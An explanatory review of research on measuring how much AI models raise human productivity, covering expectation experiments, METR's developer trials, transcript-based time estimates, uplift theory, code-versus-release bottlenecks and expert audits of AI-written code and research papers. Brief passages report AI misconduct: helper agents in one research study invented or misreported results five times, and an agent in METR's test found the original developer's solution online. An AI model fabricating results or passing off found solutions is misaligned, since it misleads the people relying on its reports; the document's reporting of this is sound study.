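They greatly overestimated the difference the AI made. On average, their estimates from before and after the task were about 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it, a difference of nearly 13. The actual difference was between one and two letters.

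The researchers told about half of the participants that the system made people perform worse and feel more stressed. This group still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up with 90 people, those who had to pass a test on the negative description before continuing became less optimistic, but on average they still expected the system to make them faster.

If expectations caused the improvement, people who believed more strongly in the AI should have improved more. But when Kloft and colleagues revealed the deception, 27 people said they had fully believed in the AI, 27 said they had been suspicious, and 10 said they had never believed in it, and the full believers had improved no more than the others. People may not have remembered their earlier beliefs accurately once they knew the truth.

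A later experiment found no improvement. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse. They presented it once as an ordinary mouse, once as one with predictive AI, and once as one that AI adjusted using a sensor on the student's other hand. They also staged a connection error to make the story believable. The students expected to do better with the supposed AI, but their speed, accuracy, and ratings of effort and ease of use didn't change. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed one as small as Kloft's. The researchers describe earlier results as mixed.

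So expecting help seems to improve performance on simple, fast tasks little or not at all, even when it greatly raises people's estimates of how well they do. Longer work might be different, because someone who expects good answers may try harder or check less. Since researchers can't give people a fake chatbot, they can instead mislead them about which real one they are using. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* did this with 162 people and six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. What people were told about their model made almost no difference to the quality of the work.

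The description may still have affected how people worked. In one task, inventing funny acronyms, people who had seen an inflated description submitted text that was about twice as close to the model's own wording as people who had seen a deflated one. But the strongest model could not be given an inflated description, nor the weakest a deflated one, so the first group also had weaker models on average. Some of the difference could come from the models rather than the descriptions.

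### A smaller model

Comparing one real model with another avoids having to ask people to work without AI, which many now refuse to do. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, May 2026) reports a comparison of this kind, in which 112 people answered nine questions about a 406-page flight manual. Each person had the manual and a chatbot that searched it for relevant passages and used them to write an answer. The chatbots ran on versions of Meta's Llama with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. People didn't know which version they had.

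Replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with the 8-billion-parameter one made no detectable difference to how well people did, although a small difference could have gone undetected with only 37 or 38 people per group. Both groups did better than people with the smallest model. The models came from different releases of Llama, so size wasn't the only thing that varied.

People probably made up for some of the smaller model's weaknesses. They usually began by pasting in the question. If the answer looked wrong, they split the question into parts, added context, or gave the chatbot a passage they had found in the manual. When Froma and colleagues put the original questions to the same three chatbots once, without follow-up, each chatbot did worse than the people using it.

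This shows that the people added something to the model, but not whether the model helped them. The experiment had no group with only the manual, and someone who searched it by hand might have done equally well. Without that group, we can't calculate the gain or the synergy. The comparison also put the model alone at a disadvantage, since it had one attempt and people had many. Software that automatically rephrased each question might have closed some of the gap.

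Users' ratings would have been a poor guide to which model to use. People did about equally well with the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models, but the larger one got a combined questionnaire score of 7.7 and the smaller one 4.4. People did worst with the smallest model tested, which got 7.0.

### Equal results at unequal cost

A weaker model that leads to the same result may demand more work from its user, and a grader who sees only the finished answer will miss it. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, tried to measure this work in 226 sessions in which people and models planned trips, analysed tables, summarised research or made charts. They counted the tokens that each side wrote:

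cost = user's tokens + 0.5 × model's tokens

The model's tokens count for half because reading is usually faster than writing. The researchers then compared quality with cost:

productivity = z(quality) − z(cost)

Here z is the number of standard deviations a value is above or below the average for that task. A session whose quality is one standard deviation above average and whose cost is half a standard deviation below average scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

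Among travel plans with the top quality rating, the one that used the most tokens took 60,324, about 70 times as many as the one that used the fewest (854). These are the two extremes, and tokens are a rough measure of effort, but large differences appeared in all four tasks.

Longer conversations went with better summaries of research (a correlation of 0.55) but worse charts (−0.48). A long session may improve a summary by adding material, while a long session about a chart may mean that something keeps going wrong. Nobody assigned people to longer or shorter sessions, so the correlations don't show how changing the length would affect the quality of the work.

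After accounting for quality, Imai and colleagues found that only one of six user ratings, satisfaction, was reliably lower in sessions that took more work. In the chart task, people who had put in more work were more confident in the result, even though it was no better. Someone who spent an hour correcting a model may therefore be surer of the result than someone who got it immediately.

### What removal leaves out

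Most of these experiments compare results while people have the model, so they can't show what people learn or forget. Vaccaro and colleagues give this as a limit of their 2026 analysis. Learning and forgetting also make the person-alone score harder to interpret. Suppose the analyst would score 60 alone if she had never used the model and scores 66 with it. After a year of leaving the hard parts to the model, she might score only 57 without it, so researchers would measure a gain of 9 points, 3 of which come from skills she has lost. If she had learned from the model instead, she might score 63 without it, and they would measure a gain of only 3. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to test people without the model at the start and again months later, alongside people who never had it.

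Trials of fixed tasks also give a wrong measure of the model's contribution to work that people take on only because they have a model. Suppose the council has 3,000 written comments from passengers. The analyst can sort them in an afternoon with the model, but sorting them by hand would take two weeks, so without the model she would leave them out. A trial that made her sort them both ways would measure the model's contribution as two weeks saved, when what it added was a section of the report.

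Removing one kind of help at a time can also mislead when two kinds depend on each other. Suppose the comments help her only when she has the model. Without the model, she scores 60 with or without the comments. She scores 66 with the model alone and 74 with both. Removing the comments lowers her score by 8 points, and removing the model lowers it by 14. These losses add up to 22, although the model and the comments together raised her score by only 14.

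When two kinds of help overlap, the losses from removing each one separately add up to less than the two contribute together. Suppose a person scores 60 with no help, 64 with a search engine, 66 with the model and 67 with both. If the person has both, removing the search engine lowers the score by 1 point and removing the model lowers it by 3, though together they added 7. Each loss correctly measures what the person would lose if everything else stayed in place, but it can't be read as a share of the total gain.

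The 2024 meta-analysis left out tasks that a person or an AI couldn't do alone, because its method required a separate score for each. If people and models help each other most on those tasks, the average synergy of −0.23 doesn't include their best work together.

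## What can be measured when people will not work without the model?

A trial that compares work with and without a model needs people who will do some of their work without it, and many programmers no longer want to. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR repeated its trial of experienced developers with newer tools, developers avoided working without AI so often that the results are unreliable.

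Researchers can still compare two models, estimate from records how long the work would have taken without a model, or count the finished products. These methods measure different things, which is one reason their results range from a few percent to a factor of 13.

### METR's second trial

The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. As before, developers submitted tasks, which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new developers, tasks took an estimated 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so the results would be inconclusive even if nothing had gone wrong in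 the trial.

More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even though METR paid them $50 an hour for tasks they chose themselves. The people who expect the most from AI were probably the most likely to stay out of the trial. If AI does save them more time than it saves others, the trial understates the average time saved. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial and thinks the lower rate made developers more reluctant to take part, but it attributes their reluctance mainly to higher expectations of AI.

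Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers who joined also said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

A few such tasks can make a large difference to the measured saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, nine of which take 100 minutes by hand and 96 with AI. The tenth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If she submits only the nine, the measured saving is 4 percent. If she submits all ten, the saving is 23 percent when averaged on a logarithmic scale, as in the first trial, and her total hours fall by 53 percent.

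This bias depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with. They had some idea in the first trial, so the missing tasks probably make the measured saving too small, though perhaps by less than the developers would expect.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task after learning they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. Giving up at random would only have made the trial less precise, but if they gave up on work that was going slowly, the remaining no-AI tasks were unusually quick, which again makes AI look less helpful.

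Coding agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a job over many steps. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it harder for them to say how long the first task had taken. Their reported times make AI look slower than it was if they count the whole wait, and faster if they leave out the minutes they spent checking on the agent. In either case, the trial probably misses some of the benefit, because it times tasks one by one and agents let people do several at once.

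METR treats its estimates as likely lower bounds on the time saved, but these bounds aren't very informative because the intervals around the estimates extend to a 9 percent slowdown.

### Changing the comparison

METR has considered several fixes, some of which would ease one problem but worsen another. If researchers assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, nobody gains by holding back particular tasks, but more people will refuse to join and the trial will be less able to detect an effect. Giving everyone the same task also stops developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but some people must still work without AI. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade enough people to take part.

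Researchers can also give both groups a model. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. The researchers randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

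A comparison like this can help a company decide whether to upgrade, but it can't show whether working with either model is better than working without one. The speed-up also depends on how progress slows towards the end of a task. If the Opus 4.6 group barely improved the script in its last three hours, even a slightly better result from Fable 5 would count as hours saved.

Researchers can also ask people what they would give up to keep the model. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's computing power for three months with the best coding agents. In a separate question, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's staff. If a team's output is proportional to its size, giving up 40 percent of the staff breaks even when agents make each remaining person 1.67 times as productive. But these trades were hypothetical,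 and the answers measure only apparent help.

### Estimating the missing time from transcripts

Coding agents leave a transcript of each session, so researchers can see what people did and roughly how long they spent. They still need to know how long the same work would have taken by hand. Amy Deng of METR had a language model estimate this for 5,305 sessions that seven METR staff held with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. For each person and day, Deng calculated

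time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time with AI

Deng measured time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Messages at 10:02, 10:07 and 10:31 would add up to 20 minutes, and a window with messages to three agents would count only once. The measure is rough because it can miss half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing, which raises the factor, and it counts one short message as ten minutes, which lowers the factor.

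GPT-4o first summarised what the agent had done, keeping the changes to the code. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same successful output without AI. It was instructed to leave out work that the user had rejected or abandoned, and time spent setting up agents. If someone worked with Claude Code for three hours in a day and GPT-5 estimated that the output would take twelve hours without AI, the factor for that day would be 4.

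Deng checked GPT-5's time estimates against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own sessions, and one estimated eight more from the resulting code and the task descriptions. GPT-5's estimates were within a factor of two or three of the human ones on average, and the two sets correlated at 0.83 on a logarithmic scale.

This suggests that GPT-5 can distinguish long tasks from short ones, but not that its time estimates are accurate. If it doubled every estimate, the correlation would stay the same and every time savings factor would double. In most of the 34 cases, its estimate was longer than the person's. The human estimates were also guesses, since nobody had timed the work being done by hand.

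The factors ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x across the seven people. Deng considers them soft upper bounds on how much AI raised each person's productivity. When several of the staff estimated their own factors at the end of a working day, every estimate was below the calculated figure. People usually overestimate how much AI helps them, so this strongly suggests that the calculated figures are too high.

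Some of the excess comes from GPT-5's long estimates. They were based on a generic experienced engineer, but METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would take less time than that by hand. GPT-5 also tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining.

Even accurate estimates would overstate the overall gain, because people use Claude Code where they expect it to help. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and sits in meetings for the other half gets only 2.5 times as much done. People also take on work because it takes little effort with AI. One staff member would not have done about three and a half of eight sampled pieces of work without AI, and these accounted for about 47 percent of the estimated time.

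The bound is "soft" because someone might gain even more from AI in work that doesn't involve Claude Code, although Deng thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 agents at once, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. Running agents in parallel may well save time, but it may also lead people to do more tasks that matter less.

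Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, used a similar method on finished code. It studied 7,524 pull requests merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for others to review and merge into the project. Epoch had three language models estimate how long each one would have taken by hand, and used the middle estimate.

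Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days with at least 24 hours' worth of output rose from 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 8 percent a year later. The 2 percent is only two days out of 101, but the share was still 1 percent of 578 days at the end of 2025, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

The three models' estimates of which changes were bigger agreed closely, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. But for the typical pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, and the number of 24-hour days depends heavily on which model's estimates are right. The trend is more reliable than the level, unless agents have also started writing more code to achieve the same thing.

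Epoch's sample has the advantage of including everything these contributors merged, whether or not AI helped. But Epoch didn't know how many hours they worked, so it couldn't calculate a speed-up. Deng's check of GPT-5 doesn't apply to Epoch's estimates, because Epoch's models were given code changes rather than whole sessions. Epoch also treats its estimates as an upper bound because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built differently.

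### Three kinds of uplift

Both methods estimate how long today's work would have taken without the model, although nobody would have done all of it otherwise. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) relates this estimate to the gain in value, which employers usually want to know.

Suppose an analyst used to write eight short reports in an eight-hour day. With a model, she writes the same eight in 6.4 hours and spends the other 1.6 hours making dashboards. Each dashboard takes half an hour, so she makes an average of 3.2 a day. She never used to make any, because each would have taken her 10 hours by hand. Her office values a dashboard as much as a report.

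| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks: how much faster she does her old work | 8 hours / 6.4 hours | 1.25x |
| Uplift in value: how much more her day's work is worth | (8 + 3.2) / 8 | 1.4x |
| Uplift on new tasks: how much longer her new work would take by hand | (8 + 3.2 × 10) hours / 8 hours | 5x |

A trial that timed only reports would measure a 1.25x speedup, and an accurate estimate from her transcripts would be 5x. Her office gets 1.4 times as much value with the model.

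Cunningham and Whitfill prove that these measures always come in the same order under certain assumptions:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

They assume that people divide their time to produce the most value, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The inequality then follows from two comparisons.

Let L be the uplift on old tasks. With AI, the analyst could do her old work L times over in a day, which would be worth L times as much. If she chooses a different mix of work, that mix must be worth at least as much, so the uplift in value is at least L.

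Suppose a worker uses AI to take on new tasks, and does them N times as fast as she could without it. Without AI, she could have done 1/N as much of this work in a day, and it would have been worth 1/N as much. Before she had AI, she chose her old work instead, so a day of it must have been worth at least that much. The uplift in value is therefore at most N.

In the example, she could have used the model to write ten reports a day, but the mix of work she chose is worth 11.2 reports. Without the model, she could have done a fifth of that mix, worth 2.24 reports, but she wrote eight reports instead. Economists have long used the same inequality to bound changes in the cost of living.

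Stopping at 3.2 dashboards makes sense only if the office needs all eight reports. Otherwise she should make 16 dashboards and no reports, for an uplift in value of 2x, because with the model a dashboard takes less time than a report and is worth the same.

The uplift in value can be smaller than the uplift on old tasks if people spend the saved time badly. If a dashboard is worth only a tenth of a report, her day's work is worth 8.32 reports, and the uplift in value is 1.04x. This is less than the 1.25x on her old tasks because she made dashboards in the time she could have used to write two more reports. The dashboards are worth more than the extra reports only if each dashboard is worth more than 0.625 of a report.

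As METR notes, people divide their time according to how much they believe AI helps, and they can misjudge this even on short tasks. Uplift on old tasks is therefore a lower bound on the gain in value only for people who judge AI's help fairly well.

The measures differ more when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. In one of METR's examples, AI makes a programmer five times as fast at pull requests but no faster at writing documents. Using a simple formula for the value of each mix of pull requests and documents, the uplift is 1.67x on old tasks, 2.24x in value and 3x on new tasks.

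METR calls work that someone does only because AI has reduced the effort it takes a "Cadillac task". For example, Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them began using Claude Code to build personal apps, which would previously have taken months. He had hardly built any before, which suggests they were never worth months of effort to him. Saving those months made him only slightly better off.

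The same problem can affect estimates for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Claude raises productivity by roughly 17 percent, based on time savings of 80 percent on the requests people made. METR thinks this is probably too high, because Tamkin and McCrory applied those savings to whole categories of work. Someone who asks Claude to turn her notes into a memo may save 80 percent of the time on that memo and much less on the other memos she has to write.

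### From code to finished software

Another way to measure the value of extra work is to follow it until somebody uses it. Software is convenient for this because developers leave records at each stage.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer by using AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

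AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate was that AI had raised output by a factor of 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The two most cautious methods gave smaller estimates that chance could explain.

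A public target also gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues take these checks as evidence that developers weren't gaming the target, but not that the extra code was valuable.

The extra code also brought more review work and more spending on AI tools, neither of which was included in the target. Pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review took over much of the work. Spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026.

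Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a company can keep hard-to-maintain code for years without undoing it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that pull requests with signs of AI use had a lower review rate, typically by about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. The people who use AI most may work in places where review is rarer, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that people neglect AI-written code in particular.

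Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed output further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the adopter's own year may have been using it privately.

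The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own.

| Output | Relative to working without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Commits rose by 180 percent, while releases rose by 30 percent. Someone who measured productivity by lines of code would conclude that AI had made developers 17 times as productive.

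Demirer and colleagues also looked at new apps on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, though hardly at all on SourceForge. But the total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise on any of the four.

### Low value, bottlenecks or delay

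Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between code and releases mainly to bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it and prepare it for release. The elasticity of substitution measures how far extra code can make up for limited human effort. Their data fit a value of 0.25, which means code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it.

A simplified version with a single stage shows what this implies. Suppose code and human effort matter equally and both start at 1:

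releases = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, releases rise to 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise them only to 1.26. Better coding tools would then add almost nothing to releases until something else speeds up the human work.

But low-value code could produce the same pattern. A developer who writes ten scripts that she uses only once each adds commits but no releases, however quickly her colleagues review them. The number of releases can also understate progress, since a team that publishes once a month may put twice as many improvements into each release.

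At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load per reviewer doubled and AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merging, which is direct evidence of a bottleneck in review. The company still merged about twice as many pull requests per developer, partly by having people review a smaller share of them. A bottleneck may therefore reduce how carefully people check work before it reduces output.

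The app figures fit the low-value explanation better, because the share of new apps that fail to find even a modest audience has grown. But good apps can take time to find users, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. Their data also leave out software that companies build for internal use. A tool that saves 20 accountants an hour a week could be worth a lot without appearing in an app store.

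Delay could matter inside companies as well. At the company with the doubling target, the estimated effect of adopting AI grew from 1.51 times after three months to 1.99 times after nine. A study that stopped at three months would have missed much of this gain, though other changes at the company may have contributed.

Researchers could test these explanations separately. If teams randomly assigned extra reviewers release more, review was a bottleneck. If recent apps catch up with older ones after a year or two, people were slow to discover them. If neither happens, low value becomes the more likely explanation.

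Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents more than double what individual researchers there achieve. His estimate relies on those assumptions to convert code into value. Measuring a whole organisation's progress avoids having to value each piece of work, so measuring Anthropic's actual progress would be a useful check.

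METR later made such an assessment. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The 12x and 1.9x figures measure different things, and even a real twelvefold gain for individuals wouldn't necessarily make a company progress twelve times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded the staff's answers as very weak evidence. It attributed about 80 percent of the faster progress to AI, but with great uncertainty, because it couldn't compare Anthropic with the same company working without AI.

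Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

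## What do experts find when they audit the work?

Estimates of the hours a model saved and counts of the code it produced don't measure how good the work is. Judging that takes an expert audit, in which people who know the subject read the work and look for faults, preferably without knowing who or what produced it. Researchers have run audits on code, research papers, research ideas and office documents, and the experts often found faults that automatic tests or earlier readers had missed.

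### How to design an audit

Suppose the council collects 20 reports that analysts wrote with a model and 20 that they wrote without one. A manager who knows which are which may grade the reports written with the model higher because she paid for it, or lower because she distrusts it. To prevent this, an organiser can hide from the auditors which reports involved the model, then ask them to guess after they finish grading. If their guesses are no better than chance, their opinions of AI probably had little effect on the grades.

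Style could still reveal the model's involvement, and polished prose can raise a grade by itself. An editor can address both problems by rewriting every report in the same plain style and layout, while a second person checks that the rewriting hasn't fixed or added any errors. Because good presentation has some value to the council, auditors can grade the plain version for accuracy first and the original for presentation later.

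The organiser should set the grading criteria before anyone reads a report. Otherwise, an auditor who dislikes a report can decide afterwards that its weakest feature matters most. Good criteria are specific, such as "every figure matches its source" or "the council could act on this without further work".

Auditors also miss errors, and the organiser can estimate how many by planting some. Suppose she plants ten errors in the reports, such as a total that covers only eleven months, and an auditor catches six. If the auditor also finds 12 errors that nobody planted, the reports probably contained about 12 / 0.6 = 20 unplanted errors. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Some types are harder to find than others (Park and colleagues' readers caught contradictions far more often than missing steps), so the organiser should plant several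 types. She should also include some work that is known to be sound, because an auditor who rejects everything would score well on planted errors alone.

A second auditor helps to show whether a grade reflects the report or the person who happened to grade it. Some agreement is luck. If two auditors each accept 80 percent of the reports at random, they will agree on 68 percent of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

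kappa = (actual agreement − agreement by luck) / (1 − agreement by luck)

If the auditors actually agree on 84 percent, kappa is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5, which is halfway between luck and perfect agreement.

The organiser should also record how long the auditors had, because "no errors found" means little if they had only three minutes. The readers who accepted more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained on human approval had a three-minute limit.

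Even a perfect audit of the first 20 reports would show only how good they are. To learn what the same analysts would have written alone, the council needs the other 20 reports and random assignment.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers check code with automated tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Tests are fast and consistent, so many benchmarks use them to grade models. But they reveal little about whether other programmers could read and maintain the code.

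METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automated tests with human review on 18 tasks from the trial with experienced developers. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task. Its patches (sets of code changes) passed all of the original developers' tests 38 percent of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and looked for five kinds of fault: code that didn't do what the task required, too few tests, poor documentation, bad formatting and other quality problems. Every patch had at least three of the five, so none was ready to merge.

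Four of the 15 had passed the original tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't correctly do what the task required.

In several other attempts, the agent found the original developer's solution online. METR excluded these attempts because counting them would have credited the model with someone else's work.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a patch that had passed the tests, and 42 minutes to fix the average patch overall. The original developers had spent about 78 minutes on the average task. At face value, these figures suggest that even a typical faulty patch would save time, yet developers in the trial were slower with AI. Their use of AI differed from this test, in which an agent worked alone. The estimates also leave out the time people spend writing instructions and waiting, and METR calls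 them very rough.

The reviewers in this audit were not the projects' maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, and they knew that an agent had written the code. METR (2026) improved on both points by having four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 patches by five models without being told who had written each one. The patches were solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that grades code with automated tests. Maintainers saw only patches that had passed these tests, and METR counted the rest as failures.

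METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. This shows how noisy a single expert verdict can be, although the maintainers also lacked some of their usual automatic checks.

To allow for this noise, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. If maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's patches, METR reported 50 percent. The adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. More generally,

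share of good patches = (a − f) / (t − f)

where a is the share of all patches that maintainers accept, t is the share of good patches they accept, and f is the share of bad ones they accept. With a at 34 percent and t at 68 percent, the answer is 50 percent if f is zero but only 41 percent if f is 10 percent. METR didn't measure f, which would have required planting patches with known faults.

After the adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower on average with maintainers than on the automated tests. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for style or for not following the project's conventions, but rejected others because the patch broke different code or didn't solve the problem.

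The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their patches after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce acceptable code, and suspects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. But maintainers ignored the usual requirement to include tests, which made the audit more lenient.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests written for a particular change may reject other valid solutions. METR had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests, and they found a valid one for only one of 27 problems. If such cases are more common than this small check suggests, the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments is smaller than 24 points.

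The newest model in the audit was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. OpenAI has since stopped recommending the benchmark, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training. The audit is good evidence that passing tests is not the same as being acceptable, but the gap between the two may be larger or smaller for today's models.

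### Two research papers

There are no tests to pass for a research question nobody has answered. Researchers can submit a model's paper to a conference without saying who wrote it, but reviewers often have little time or know little about the exact question. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

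Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried another approach, which they call a shadow evaluation. They found two teams that had just submitted papers to NeurIPS and hadn't yet made them public, so an agent couldn't look up the findings. They gave an agent each team's central question but not its paper. Members of the team, who had spent months on the question, graded the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

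One question was about the "personas" that language models can take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers.

The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first got a 2 and the second a 1.

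The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result, with almost no human help. Nearly all the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues searched the records for faked or hidden results and found none in the papers. Helper agents had invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught it each time.

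The papers failed because of poor judgement about what to do with the hypotheses. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches in its first 14 hours and rejected each after small experiments. It then spent most of its remaining time arguing that no such method could work. The author who graded that paper called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both papers relied on hand-picked examples or artificial changes to data, and both authors found the writing dense and hard to follow.

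The agents regularly asked an AI reviewer to assess their drafts, and in 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the authors later raised, mixed with minor ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but neither started over. Both stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

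Kirgis and colleagues then gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software. It found a more realistic dataset but repeated many of the other mistakes. It also used up its whole budget in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to defend. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and also disclose that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, since anyone can check a page limit or see that an experiment used hand-picked examples. But it could affect how they would score a better paper. The graders weren't given any good papers with the source hidden, so nobody knows how often they would have accepted one. The AI reviewer's 15 rejections also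 don't show that it can recognise good research, because it might reject everything.

The audit also doesn't measure how much the agents could have helped the original teams. A researcher who used the agents' literature review and working experiments, but made the important decisions herself, might have finished her paper sooner.

### Research ideas before and after the work

A reviewer of a research proposal has to guess how the research would turn out. In 2024, Chenglei Si and others at Stanford University asked experts to rate ideas from a language model and from human researchers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the model's ideas as more novel, which suggested that models might already be good at the most creative part of research.

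Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether the ideas lived up to their ratings. They randomly assigned each of 43 recruited researchers an idea from a human or from an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their ideas and wrote short papers about them. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

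| Average rating (1 to 10) | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | Model's ideas: before | Model's ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the work, and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. Only 43 projects were enough to detect this difference because comparing each idea's scores before and after the work removes much of the variation between good and bad ideas.

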